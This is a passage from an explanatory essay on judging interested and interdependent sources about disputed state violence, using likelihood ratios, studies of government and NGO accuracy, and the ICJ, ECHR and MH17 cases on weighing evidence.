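In the earlier example, a careful NGO's accusation had a likelihood ratio of 16. If two such NGOs investigate separately and both blame State A, the ratios multiply to 256, and even odds become a probability of about 0.996. If both rely on the same witness, the second accusation adds nothing and the probability stays at about 0.94. The accusation is therefore about 15 times as likely to be wrong when the NGOs share a witness as when they investigate separately.

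The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, sets out the general rule:

*joint likelihood ratio = first source's ratio × (probability that the second source agrees with the first if the claim is true ÷ probability that it agrees if the claim is false)*

The table applies this rule to a second NGO after the first has blamed State A.

| What the second NGO does | Probability that it agrees if State A is responsible | Probability that it agrees if State A is not | Joint likelihood ratio | Probability that State A is responsible |
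|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates separately | 0.80 | 0.05 | 256 | 0.996 |
| Questions the same witness but also examines the crater | 0.90 | 0.30 | 48 | 0.98 |
| Always repeats the first NGO's accusation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16 | 0.94 |
| Repeats half of the first NGO's accusations, chosen at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 16 | 0.94 |

The last row shows that a source can disagree often and still add nothing. Its agreement counts as evidence only if it is more likely when the accusation is true than when it is false. The second row shows that sources don't have to be completely separate to add evidence. As Goldman points out, someone who starts from another person's reasons, looks for flaws and finds none has added evidence, provided they would have dissented had they found one.

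A thousand web pages that copy the first NGO leave the ratio at 16, while two independent reports with ratios of 5 each multiply to 25. A model that counted pages would therefore pick the wrong side. Goldman also rejects the idea that a listener should assume sources are independent until someone shows a connection. Experts in one field often share teachers and sources even if they have never spoken to each other.

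*Circular reporting*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, defines the term as information that appears to come from several independent sources but really comes from one. Its classic example is a set of forged papers about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. A foreign intelligence service had told American agencies about the supposed deal months before the Americans obtained copies of the papers, so the reports and the papers could easily look like separate evidence.

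The Carnegie Endowment (2004) notes that no unclassified CIA assessment before 2002 had discussed Iraqi attempts to get uranium from Africa. In October 2002, a joint estimate by the American agencies said that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore and yellowcake". In the same month the CIA's director, George Tenet, told the White House that the reporting was weak, and officials cut a line about African uranium from a presidential speech, according to Senate findings quoted in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*

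In February 2003, American officials told the International Atomic Energy Agency that "two streams of reporting" suggested Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, though they admitted that they could not confirm the reports. The briefing appears in a declassified document on the Justice Department's website. The agency examined the papers on the alleged deal and announced the next month that they were not authentic. Two streams of reporting deserve more confidence than one only if they come from different original sources, and the agency could not tell from the number alone whether they did.

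### Which evidence can a model check?

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He uses "novice" to mean someone who can't settle the question from their own knowledge. A current model may have a lot of information about missiles, but it is a novice about what happened in the market. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime, and the model is in much the same position.

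Goldman suggests that if one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other leaves points unanswered, the first probably knows more. A model can list the NGO's claims about the crater and check which ones State A has answered. It can often redo the trajectory calculation too, which most novices could not do. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses also give them. A government with enough lawyers can give a polished answer to every point, even when it is wrong.

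Agreement is harder to assess because the sources may not be independent. A model can follow citations, compare dates and wording, and detect that nine articles misspell the same victim's name. It can't tell from published text whether two researchers spoke on the phone or attended the same private briefing, so finding no link between two reports is only weak evidence that they are independent.

A model can easily look up a source's credentials, but it may not learn much from them about a dispute between states. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because an institution certifies people who have mastered its methods and share its basic beliefs. If State B's government accredits a forensic laboratory, the accreditation may be good evidence of technical skill, but it is poor evidence that the laboratory would publish a result that embarrassed State B.

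A source's interests are often among the easiest things to discover. Goldman cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap alone doesn't show which group was more accurate, since companies may have chosen to fund studies of their most promising drugs. Knowing the sources' interests also helps a novice choose between them only when one side has more at stake than the other, and in the market strike both governments have a great deal at stake.

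Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Most people today can't tell whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Similarly, a denial that State A issued ten years ago may be checkable now because an archive has opened or an officer has confessed. Goldman observes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. A model with retrieval can run that search, but it will find only disputes that have been settled, so a government that burns its archives may look more honest than one that opens them.

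## How accurate have governments and advocates been when they had a stake?

Anyone who looks up a source's track record will find its scandals first, and these show how it can go wrong but not how often. If a ministry has published a thousand casualty figures and journalists still write about three false ones, those three may be its only errors, or the only ones anyone investigated. To estimate an error rate, researchers have to take a whole class of claims, including the dull ones, and compare them with evidence the source could not easily influence. They have done this for economic growth and deaths from COVID-19, two figures that governments often want to look better than they are.

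### Official figures against outside measurements

Autocrats have an obvious reason to report fast growth, and outsiders usually depend on the government's own statistics to measure it. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) compared those statistics with satellite records of light at night. Places generally get brighter as they get richer, and a statistics office can't easily fake the satellite data. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

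Light does not measure output directly, so Martinez compared autocracies with democracies. Suppose 10% more light goes with 3% more reported output in democracies. The same should be true in autocracies if they report output as honestly and light is related to output in the same way there. But autocracies reported more growth for the same increase in light. Martinez's main estimate is that they overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% is reported as 2.7%. After twenty years at those rates, the official statistics would show an economy 70% larger than at the start, when it had actually grown by 49%.

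In an earlier working paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?*, Martinez (2017) tested whether autocracies' economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation or electrification explained the gap, and none of them did. The gap also widened when governments had more to gain from a good figure: in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid and its government no longer had that reason to look poor. It is hard to see how differences in street lighting would explain why the gap widened before elections.

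The 35% figure measures how much more autocracies exaggerate growth than democracies do, so it would miss any exaggeration common to both. It is also an average, so applying it to every autocracy would understate growth in the honest ones and overstate it in the worst. Other economists, who let the relationship between light and output vary by country, estimate markedly less manipulation.

During the pandemic, governments had a reason to report low death counts, because a high toll suggested they had handled it badly. Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared official COVID-19 deaths with excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above what was expected from earlier years. Their undercount ratio is excess deaths divided by the official count. If a country would normally have 50,000 deaths in some period,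 but had 56,000 and attributed 2,000 of them to COVID-19, its ratio would be 3.

Many countries reported their COVID-19 deaths very accurately, but Nicaragua, Russia and Uzbekistan reported far too few. In Tajikistan, excess deaths were about a hundred times the official count.

A high ratio of excess deaths to officially reported deaths does not prove that anyone lied. *A comprehensive look at the COVID-19 pandemic death toll* (Simonsen and Viboud, 2021) points out that the accuracy of official counts depends on how much a country tests. A poor country with few tests will miss deaths even if its ministers are honest. Excess deaths also include people who died of other causes because hospitals were full, while lockdowns lowered the figure by preventing some deaths that would have happened in a normal year.

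Russia's shortfall is harder to blame on a lack of information, because its government published two sets of figures. The monthly figures, which covered confirmed and suspected COVID-19 deaths, were much higher than the daily ones. But the World Health Organization's dashboard showed the daily figures, as Karlinsky and Kobak explain. A model that took the official Russian toll from the dashboard would have repeated the lower figure.

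Excess mortality figures come from governments' own death registers, so the comparison leaves out countries that don't count their dead or don't publish the count. These probably include the countries with the worst records.

Outsiders can't calculate a similar error rate for intelligence, because governments publish only a selection of it. The best-known failure is the claims about Iraq's weapons in 2002 and 2003. American agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and American and British leaders used such judgments to argue for war. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched for the weapons, found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme. Official inquiries put much of the blame on poor sources and untested assumptions, although President Bush had appointed one of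 those inquiries.

Before the 2003 war, Iraq's government said it had no weapons of mass destruction. This was true, but the denial deserved little weight because the government had lied about such weapons in the early 1990s and would have denied having them either way.

### Governments as judges of other governments

The US State Department has published yearly reports on human rights in other countries since the 1970s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025), Congress asked for the reports when it sought to withhold security assistance from governments that persistently committed gross violations. A harsh report on an ally could therefore be awkward, although the US has seldom used the reports to cut off aid. Some officials worried from the start about describing allies' abuses in public, and critics said the first editions were thin and lacked objectivity.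 Later editions were longer and more accurate, and many observers came to consider them authoritative.

*How Are These Pictures Different?* (2001), by the political scientists Steven Poe, Sabine Carey and Tanya Vazquez, compared the US State Department's human rights reports with Amnesty International's for the years 1976 to 1995. It used scores on a five-point scale of political terror, which runs from countries where the state rarely imprisons or tortures people for their views to countries where state violence threatens the whole population. The two sources usually described countries similarly. In the earlier years, though, the State Department tended to be kinder than Amnesty to America's friends and trading partners, and harsher on left-wing governments. These differences shrank over time.

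Neither the State Department nor Amnesty is neutral, so a difference between their accounts can't show which was wrong. Agreement between them is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department's information may come from NGOs, among others, so the two accounts may share witnesses, and some of the department's text may come from Amnesty itself. The direction of the differences is more informative, because they lined up with American friendships, which a mere shortage of information would not easily explain.

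A few years later, the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights (2003), an American advocacy group, testified on the reports. It praised much of the work for its objectivity and rigour and called the overall product sound. It also found serious omissions and distortions in several chapters, and attributed many of them to the kind of political expedience it remembered from the 1980s.

The human rights reports that the State Department released on 12 August 2025 came close to a natural experiment, because two administrations had worked on the same account of 2024. Officials had largely completed the reports by the end of the Biden administration, according to CBS News' *State Dept. human rights reports scale back criticism of El Salvador*. The Trump administration then revised them and added a note that they had been "adjusted" to be "aligned to the administration's executive orders". The events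 of 2024 were over by then, so although new information may have arrived, most of the changes probably reflect new choices about what to report.

Psaledakis and Pamuk (2025) reported for Reuters that the new edition of the State Department's annual human rights reports was much softer on El Salvador and Israel, whose governments were strong partners of President Trump, and tougher on Brazil and South Africa, with which Washington had quarrelled. CBS News also found harsher assessments of the United Kingdom and Germany. Michigan Public's *State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights* (2025) describes how the department dropped the subject of El Salvador's prisons, which the earlier edition had criticised. The new edition said there were "no credible reports of significant human rights abuses" in El Salvador.

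The department said it had streamlined the reports and brought them closer to what the law requires. This is partly right. The new edition has no dedicated sections on fair trials, privacy, freedom of movement or elections, among other subjects, and the Congressional Research Service confirms that the statute does not explicitly require them. But streamlining should have affected the reports on friends and rivals about equally. According to an NPR count cited by the New Lines Institute, reports were a third shorter on average, while El Salvador's was 75% shorter. Bibbins Sedaca writes in *What to know about the State Department’s new Human Rights Reports* that the report on Israel went from over 22,000 words to under 1,500. Streamlining also doesn't explain the added criticism of Brazil.

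Human Rights Watch (2025) accused the administration of omitting key sections and manipulating its accounts of certain countries. Human Rights Watch is an advocate with its own influence to protect, but this matters little to its claim about the missing sections, which anyone can check by comparing the two editions. Its warning that the changes put human rights defenders at risk is a prediction and depends much more on its judgment.

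These changes make the department's silence less informative. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a country's prisons are terrible, and the department never criticises decent ones. If its drafters used to leave out terrible conditions one time in ten, their silence lowered that probability to 9%. If they now leave them out nine times in ten for a friendly government, silence lowers it only to 47%. Readers who have not noticed the change will be falsely reassured. This matters because the reports have informed asylum cases and Congress's decisions on foreign aid, according to Freedom House, which rates countries on political freedom.

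The department's spokeswoman, Tammy Bruce, said she expected the next edition to show more clearly which issues the Trump administration cared about, The Spokesman-Review reported. In November 2025 the department reportedly told its embassies to cover diversity policies, the prevalence of abortion, and gender-transition surgery among children. The department had cut the previous edition to focus it on what the statute requires, and the Congressional Research Service observed that these additions seemed to depart from that focus.

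By October 2026 the two sources that Poe and colleagues had compared were attacking each other directly. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called Amnesty a "fraud", and Usmani (2026) replied on Amnesty's American website, in *Marco Rubio Called Amnesty International a "Fraud." We Call His Bluff*, that Rubio had attacked human rights norms. Each side has a stake in the other's reputation, so neither verdict helps much in judging whose reports are accurate.

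### Advocates

Advocates choose what to investigate, and their choices can mislead readers even when every report is correct. Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005) counted Amnesty's background reports and press releases on 148 countries between 1986 and 2000. Amnesty wrote more about countries with worse abuses, but it also wrote more about powerful states, countries that received American military aid, countries that were already in the news and countries it had covered before. Its staff wanted to write where they might have some influence. This is sensible for a campaign, but it makes the number of Amnesty reports on a country a poor measure of how bad abuses are there. A model that has read fifty reports on one country and two on another could easily mistake the difference in coverage for a difference in abuses.

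Hill, Moore and Mukherjee (2013), in *Information Politics Versus Organizational Incentives*, asked when Amnesty is likely to exaggerate. In their account, Amnesty has a reason to vet its information carefully because it needs people to believe it, but it also has to stay visible, which may tempt it to inflate an allegation. They argue that heavy news coverage increases the temptation, because a human rights organisation can hardly stay silent about a widely reported abuse, even when its information is poor. Domestic human rights groups have the opposite effect because they supply better information from inside the country.

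If they are right, an accusation Amnesty makes in the first week of a heavily covered war, in a country with few local groups, deserves more caution than one it publishes about a prison that gets little press, after two years of interviews. Their work is about when exaggeration becomes more likely, and it does not show that Amnesty usually exaggerates.

Many organisations, including the United Nations, repeated the exaggerated claim that 75% of Liberian women and girls were raped during the country's civil war. The political scientists Cohen and Hoover Green showed that the figure is inaccurate. They explain its spread by a conflict between an advocate's short-term need for drama and its long-term need for credibility. A shocking percentage helps an organisation raise funds this year, while any damage to its reputation comes later.

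They also worry about other victims. In neighbouring Sierra Leone, 9% of women and girls reported rape. That is a catastrophe, but an audience that has learned to expect 75% may not think so, and so the exaggeration could harm the cause it was supposed to help.

Advocates can also pass on a government's falsehood. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a fifteen-year-old girl who gave only the name Nayirah told members of Congress that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators in a Kuwaiti hospital and leave them to die. Her audience did not know that her father was Kuwait's ambassador in Washington, or that a public relations firm working for a group funded by Kuwait's government had helped prepare her testimony. Amnesty published a similar account that December and said over 300 babies had died. After the war its investigators found no reliable evidence for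 the story, and Amnesty withdrew it.

A listener in 1990 could have discounted a claim from the Kuwaiti government. But Nayirah seemed to be an ordinary witness, and Amnesty, which often criticised governments on every side, seemed to be a separate source. To discount their claims too, the listener would have needed to know who Nayirah was and where Amnesty had got its number.

### When an official body changes its answer

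People often treat official status as a sign of expertise, and usually this works. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), for example, has a large scientific staff, and until late 2025 a model that repeated its position on vaccines and autism would have given users a correct answer. At the time, the agency stated on its public web page *Autism and Vaccines* that studies had shown no link between the two.

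In November 2025 the CDC replaced this with a statement that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim", saying that studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. According to CNN's Koda, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime anti-vaccine activist, directed the agency to make the change.

The agency's citations show no new discovery behind the change. It relies largely on scientific reviews from 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021, all available when it was telling parents the opposite. For the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, it acknowledges that reviewers found no association with autism and rated the evidence as strong, though it then criticises the underlying studies. For the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, the reviews found too little evidence to decide either way. A gap in the research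 on one vaccine is a reason to study it, but it isn't evidence of harm. No study can rule out every possible effect, so an agency that consistently required this could not call any medicine safe.

Dozens of studies have found no link between childhood vaccines and autism. The CDC points out that about half of surveyed parents of autistic children believe vaccines played a part. The American Academy of Pediatrics offers a simpler explanation, which is that doctors often first identify autism between 12 and 24 months of age, when children are also getting several vaccines, so the vaccines can seem to cause the autism.

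The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", on the page with an asterisk. In April 2026 it explained in a footnote that the heading remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee. In July Cassidy said he would support the nominee for CDC director after changes to the agency's statement, according to *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026). By September the CDC stated in a new footnote that scientists had not identified the root causes of autism, but it had kept its claim that the heading was not evidence-based. A model that retrieved only the heading would therefore report the opposite of one that retrieved the text underneath.

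Kennedy's department has been looking for causes of autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that, as of August 2026, its research had produced no evidence of a link with vaccines. President Trump had nevertheless publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism and ordered changes to childhood vaccination.

The CDC now accuses its former officials of having a motive too, saying that health agencies used the old statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy. Those officials may well have wanted parents to vaccinate their children, but that is no evidence that the statement was false. The agency's authority used to rest on specialists assessing the research and officials publishing the result. Once an activist could direct the wording, readers could no longer learn what the specialists thought from the CDC's statements on this subject, even though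 the agency kept its name and legal powers.

### What predicts accuracy

The best evidence that outside checks make a difference comes from the components of the autocracies' growth figures. Martinez explained in an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy that he found governments avoid inflating the components that third parties can verify, such as international trade, which trading partners also record. The exaggeration was concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which have no such check. Differences in honesty between countries can't explain this pattern, because the same governments, with the same wish to look successful, reported both kinds of figures. A reader should ask who else would have a record of any official number.

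Access to the facts also helps, but it can skew what organisations report. Park (2015), in *The Politics of Naming and Shaming*, analysed nearly 40,000 reports from more than 90 human rights organisations. Organisations that relied on third parties learned far more about countries with strong civil societies, so they were likely to report too much on states with good records and too little on states with bad ones. If a free press finds forty police beatings in one country and a single exile describes three in another, the second country may still be much worse. Organisations that dealt directly with governments concentrated on the worst abusers but were less likely to criticise them harshly, perhaps because they feared losing access. An NGO with an office in the capital may therefore publish less than other NGOs even if it knows more.

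A reputation for accuracy restrains a source only if errors come to light while the source still needs people to believe it. Amnesty expected to be making accusations for decades, and it publicly withdrew the incubator story. Kuwait's government needed support for one war, and American-led forces had already driven Iraq out by the time the story was discredited. A source with one very large stake may reasonably decide to sacrifice its reputation to protect that stake.

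Outsiders can find the errors in a figure more easily when its method is published. For example, readers who learn that Russia's monthly COVID-19 figures included suspected cases can see one reason they exceeded the daily figures. Readers could also follow the CDC's citations and find that the reviews it quotes do not support a link between vaccines and autism. They cannot check a percentage published without its method, such as the 75% for Liberia, and an organisation that repeats it without its source makes the error harder to trace.

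A government's accuracy also depends on the kind of claim it is making. Reporting a COVID-19 death requires a doctor to identify the cause and a ministry to accept it, while registering a death only requires an official to know that somebody died. Governments whose COVID-19 counts were far too low often published total deaths from which Karlinsky and Kobak could work out the shortfall. After the market strike, State B's count of bodies would probably deserve more trust than its count of civilians, because State B has to judge whether each of the dead was a civilian and has a reason to get that wrong. However, none of these studies measured how often ministries misstate the toll of a single strike, and people have much less time to check a strike's toll than a pandemic's.

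## What does a court ruling or a UN finding settle?

Years after the market strike, a court or a United Nations inquiry may compare the rival accounts and say who fired the missile. How much an outsider can learn from that finding depends partly on the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be before the court or inquiry states a conclusion.

### Standards of proof

| Standard | What it requires | Where it applies |
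|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Enough reliable information for a careful person to believe the claim | Most UN inquiries; arrest warrants at the International Criminal Court |
| Balance of probabilities | The claim is more likely to be true than false | Civil lawsuits in English-speaking countries |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | Criminal convictions |
| Fully conclusive evidence | The judges are fully convinced | The gravest charges against a state at the International Court of Justice |

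Courts don't attach numbers to most of these standards, but the example of the two invented NGOs shows why the differences matter. When the NGO that accuses readily blamed State A, the probability that State A was responsible rose to 0.70, which would be enough for a civil court. The cautious NGO's accusation raised it to 0.94. A criminal court that convicted everyone on evidence of that strength would be wrong about six times in a hundred, so it should require stronger evidence.

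The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the UN court that settles legal disputes between states. When Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the war of the 1990s, each side argued for the standard of proof that suited its case. Bosnia wanted the balance of probabilities, and Serbia wanted proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. The ICJ (2007) required "fully conclusive" evidence because the charge was so grave. The lawyer Marko Milanovic argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) that for practical purposes this is the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt, a phrase the judges avoided because it belongs to criminal trials.

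A high standard of proof makes a finding against a state stronger evidence that it is responsible, but makes the lack of a finding weaker evidence that it isn't. Suppose that demanding judges rule against a state in 40% of the cases where it is responsible and in 1% of the cases where it isn't. Starting from even odds, a ruling against the state raises the probability that it is responsible to about 0.98, while a ruling of "not proved" lowers it only to 0.38. If less demanding judges rule against 80% of responsible states and 10% of innocent ones, a ruling against the state raises the probability only to 0.89, but "not proved" lowers it to 0.18. Anyone who reads "not proved" as "false" will make the worst mistakes about the gravest charges, because those have the highest standard of proof.

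The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) reports that the judges in the Bosnian case found overwhelming evidence of massive killings, mostly of Bosnian Muslims, in specific areas and detention camps across Bosnia. But genocide also requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The judges were convinced of that intent only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed over 7,000 men in July 1995. The other killings might have been war crimes or crimes against humanity, but the court had no power to rule on that because its jurisdiction came only from the Genocide Convention. It found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but not that Serbia had committed it. A model that told a user the court had cleared Serbian forces of atrocities in Bosnia would be badly wrong.

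Decisions early in a criminal case can mislead readers in the other direction. In 2005 judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to throw out a genocide charge against the Bosnian Serb politician Momčilo Krajišnik. At that stage they had to decide only whether a court could convict on the prosecution's evidence. A year later, after a full trial, they acquitted him of genocide. The International Court of Justice therefore gave no weight to such preliminary rulings or to the charges in an indictment, which are one party's allegations. It thought a prosecutor's decision to leave out a genocide charge might deserve more weight.

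### How the ICJ weighs interested sources

Almost everyone who gives evidence to the International Court of Justice about a war has a stake in it. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), Nicaragua accused the United States of mining its ports and supporting the contra rebels. The United States took no part in the hearings on the facts. Two members of Nicaragua's government testified, and the American secretary of state had contradicted Nicaragua's account in a sworn statement at an earlier stage of the case.

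The International Court of Justice reasoned that a minister whose country is suing over an armed conflict will probably be anxious to say nothing that could hurt its case. Without accusing anyone of lying, it kept the parts of the ministers' evidence that went against their own governments or that nobody disputed, and treated the rest "with great reserve". Under this rule, State B's ministry could establish that soldiers were sheltering in the market, but not that State A fired the missile.

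The judges also gave special weight to officials' admissions, but read them narrowly. A reporter asked President Reagan whether the CIA should be involved in attacks such as a recent one on a Nicaraguan oil depot. Reagan defended covert action in general and refused to discuss specific operations. The court took this as an admission that the United States had something to do with the attack, but not that Americans had carried it out. In the Bosnian case, the judges did not treat a 2005 declaration by the government of Serbia and Montenegro as an admission of responsibility for Srebrenica. The government had issued it after television showed a paramilitary unit murdering six prisoners, and the judges thought its purpose was political.

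One group's apparent admission that it had mined the ports was probably false. Edgar Chamorro, a former leader of the contra group, swore that it had played no part, but that a CIA official had told him to announce that it had laid the mines. Reagan also said in an interview that the rebels had planted them. The judges nevertheless found that Reagan had authorised an American agency to mine the ports and that people it paid had laid the mines. They could draw on an announcement in the US Senate that the CIA's director had told a committee that the president had approved the mining. Anyone who believed Chamorro's group because it was incriminating itself would have blamed the wrong people.

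The court treated newspaper reports, even those that seemed objective, as support for other evidence and not as proof in themselves. It also warned that many reports may come from one source, in which case they are worth no more as evidence than that source.

In *Congo v. Uganda* (2005), the court said it would be cautious about evidence that a party had specially prepared for the case and about material from a single source. It preferred accounts given at the time by people with direct knowledge. Yet some of its most important evidence came from the Porter Commission, an inquiry that Uganda had set up into its own army. The commission, chaired by a retired British judge, questioned the people involved and let others cross-examine them. *Recent developments in reliance upon third-party fact-finding* (Becker, 2025) explains that both countries accepted the commission's report and that the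 court relied on it to find that Ugandan soldiers had looted.

Myanmar also set up an inquiry into its own forces after the army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country. The inquiry reported evidence of war crimes but not of genocide, and released its summary the day before the ICJ was due to decide on emergency measures. Myanmar had little to gain from the finding of war crimes, so that finding deserves more weight than the one on genocide, which Myanmar needed for its defense in court.

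UN reports carry considerable weight at the ICJ when their authors are independent, draw on many sources and work at the request of a UN body. The court relied heavily on the Secretary-General's 1999 report on the fall of Srebrenica, which also harshly criticized the UN's own failures. But Becker finds that the judges often skip the checks they describe. In *Congo v. Uganda*, they treated NGO reports as support for UN reports without making clear whether both relied on the same witnesses.

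### Country reports and NGO evidence

The European Court of Human Rights has more detailed tests for reports on conditions in a country, because it often has to decide whether deporting someone would expose them to torture or death. In *NA v. United Kingdom* (2008), a case about a Tamil man facing return to Sri Lanka, the court said it would consider a source's independence, reliability and objectivity. It would also consider the author's reputation, how seriously the author investigated, whether the conclusions are consistent and whether other sources support them. The court counted an author's presence in the country too, noting that governments have embassies and that UN agencies can often inspect places others can't reach.

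*Sufi and Elmi v. United Kingdom* (2011) applied these tests to Somalia. British officials had compiled a report in Nairobi from interviews with people identified only by descriptions such as "an international NGO" or "a diplomatic source". The judges accepted that sources might have good reasons to stay anonymous, but they could hardly assess the sources' reliability without knowing what they did in Somalia, or where. They were willing to use the anonymous claims as support where other evidence agreed, and treated them with caution where it didn't. A model could apply the same rule to a news story that quotes "a security official" on the market strike.

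Judges in a deportation case assess future harm and need to find only a real risk of it, so they can act on reports that would not be enough to convict anyone. In June 2013 judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals, postponed deciding whether to send Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire, to trial for crimes against humanity. The majority noted with serious concern that the prosecutor had relied heavily on NGO reports and press articles for key parts of the case. They thought such material could provide context but could not replace a proper investigation, partly because it often contained anonymous hearsay. One judge dissented and thought the majority was asking for too much so early. The prosecutor brought more evidence and the case went to trial, but the court acquitted Gbagbo in 2019.

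The Gbagbo prosecution was criticized for using NGO reports as proof of guilt. That doesn't mean the reports were wrong, and unlike a court, an NGO can't compel witnesses or seize documents.

### A disputed fact: who shot down flight MH17?

On 17 July 2014 Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 broke up over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died. Russia, Ukraine and the separatists all had strong reasons to blame someone else.

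Russia has always denied responsibility, but its explanation has changed. Four days after the crash, its defence ministry said that a Ukrainian fighter jet had been flying close to the airliner, and showed pictures of what it said were Ukrainian missile launchers. In 2015 the Russian company that makes Buk missiles said that an older type of Buk had hit the plane, fired from an area it said Ukraine controlled. In 2018 the ministry produced papers that it said showed the missile had gone to a Ukrainian unit in the Soviet era. A missile from the ground and a fighter jet can't both have destroyed the plane. Russia's denial is weak evidence, like State A's denial of the market strike, and switching theories makes each one harder to believe.

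The joint investigation team came from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine. Russia correctly objected that Ukraine was an interested party, and Ukraine's security service had supplied many of the intercepted phone calls. But other evidence did not depend on Ukraine's word. Investigators found missile fragments in the wreckage and in the bodies of the crew, and photographs and videos by several people showed a Buk launcher moving through separatist territory. The team traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade from Kursk.

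A Dutch court tested this evidence in a criminal trial. In November 2022 it found beyond reasonable doubt that a Buk missile fired from a field near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory, had brought down the plane. It rejected the defence's claims that the recordings and images were fakes. In their absence, the judges convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian separatist of murder and sentenced them to life in prison. They acquitted a fourth man, Oleg Pulatov, the only defendant who had sent lawyers, because the evidence did not show that he had contributed enough to the use of the missile. His acquittal did not change the finding about the missile, though a headline reporting only the acquittal could easily suggest that it did.

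In February 2023 the investigators also reported strong indications that President Putin had decided to supply the missile system to the separatists, but they said they did not have complete and conclusive evidence, and suspended their work. Someone summarising the case should not present this as proof that Putin supplied the missile, or as a finding that he didn't.

In May 2025 the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for civil aviation, ruled on a complaint by Australia and the Netherlands over the downing of Flight MH17. It found that Russia had broken the rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. The council's members represent 36 governments, which have their own relations with Russia to consider. Russia had walked out of the proceedings, and it later appealed to the International Court of Justice. In July 2025 the European Court of Human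 Rights also held Russia responsible. The court said it did not need to establish whether Russian soldiers or separatists had fired the missile, because Russia was answerable for both. It thought the crew had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military plane. The Kremlin called the judgment null and void.

ICAO's council and the European court could draw on the joint investigation and the Dutch trial, so the three bodies' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent investigations. The case against Russia is strong mainly because the physical evidence, images and intercepts are consistent with each other, and because a court examined them while the question was still open. A model can state as fact that a Buk missile fired from separatist territory destroyed MH17, and report that Russia denies this.

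A model should not cite the ICJ as having found who shot down MH17. Ukraine raised the plane's destruction at the ICJ in a case about the financing of terrorism. In January 2024 the judges decided that the treaty on such financing covered money and other assets that people provide, but not weapons as such, so they never ruled on who had shot the plane down.

### A disputed legal category: genocide in Myanmar and Gaza

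A missile leaves fragments that investigators can look for, but an intention to destroy a group leaves no such direct evidence unless the leaders who hold it write the plan down. Judges therefore usually have to infer the intent from what an army did. Under the ICJ's test, a pattern of conduct proves genocidal intent only if it supports no other reasonable inference.

Becker and Trapp (2026) report in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* that on 19 November 2026 the ICJ held for the first time that a state had itself committed genocide. The Gambia had brought the case over Myanmar's 2017 treatment of the Rohingya. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment, says that the judges accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 dead and found that soldiers had partly or wholly destroyed about 392 villages. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh.

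The ICJ used a UN fact-finding mission's reports with some caution, because the mission had required only reasonable grounds to believe its conclusions, but it considered the mission's method rigorous. It gave considerable weight to evidence from another UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which works to the criminal standard. The mechanism reports this on its own web page about the case, *ICJ*. It has an obvious interest in advertising the judges' approval, but EJIL: Talk! confirms the point. The court also found that Myanmar had disobeyed its order to preserve evidence.

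The vote was nine to six. The dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious violations of human rights, but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain them. *The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg, 2026) says the judges agreed that genocidal intent need not be an army's only intent, but disagreed about which explanations the evidence allowed. The court also rejected, by 14 votes to one, the claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited people to commit genocide, and it found no conclusive proof that Myanmar had imposed measures to prevent Rohingya births. Myanmar's government, which says its forces were fighting terrorists, called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

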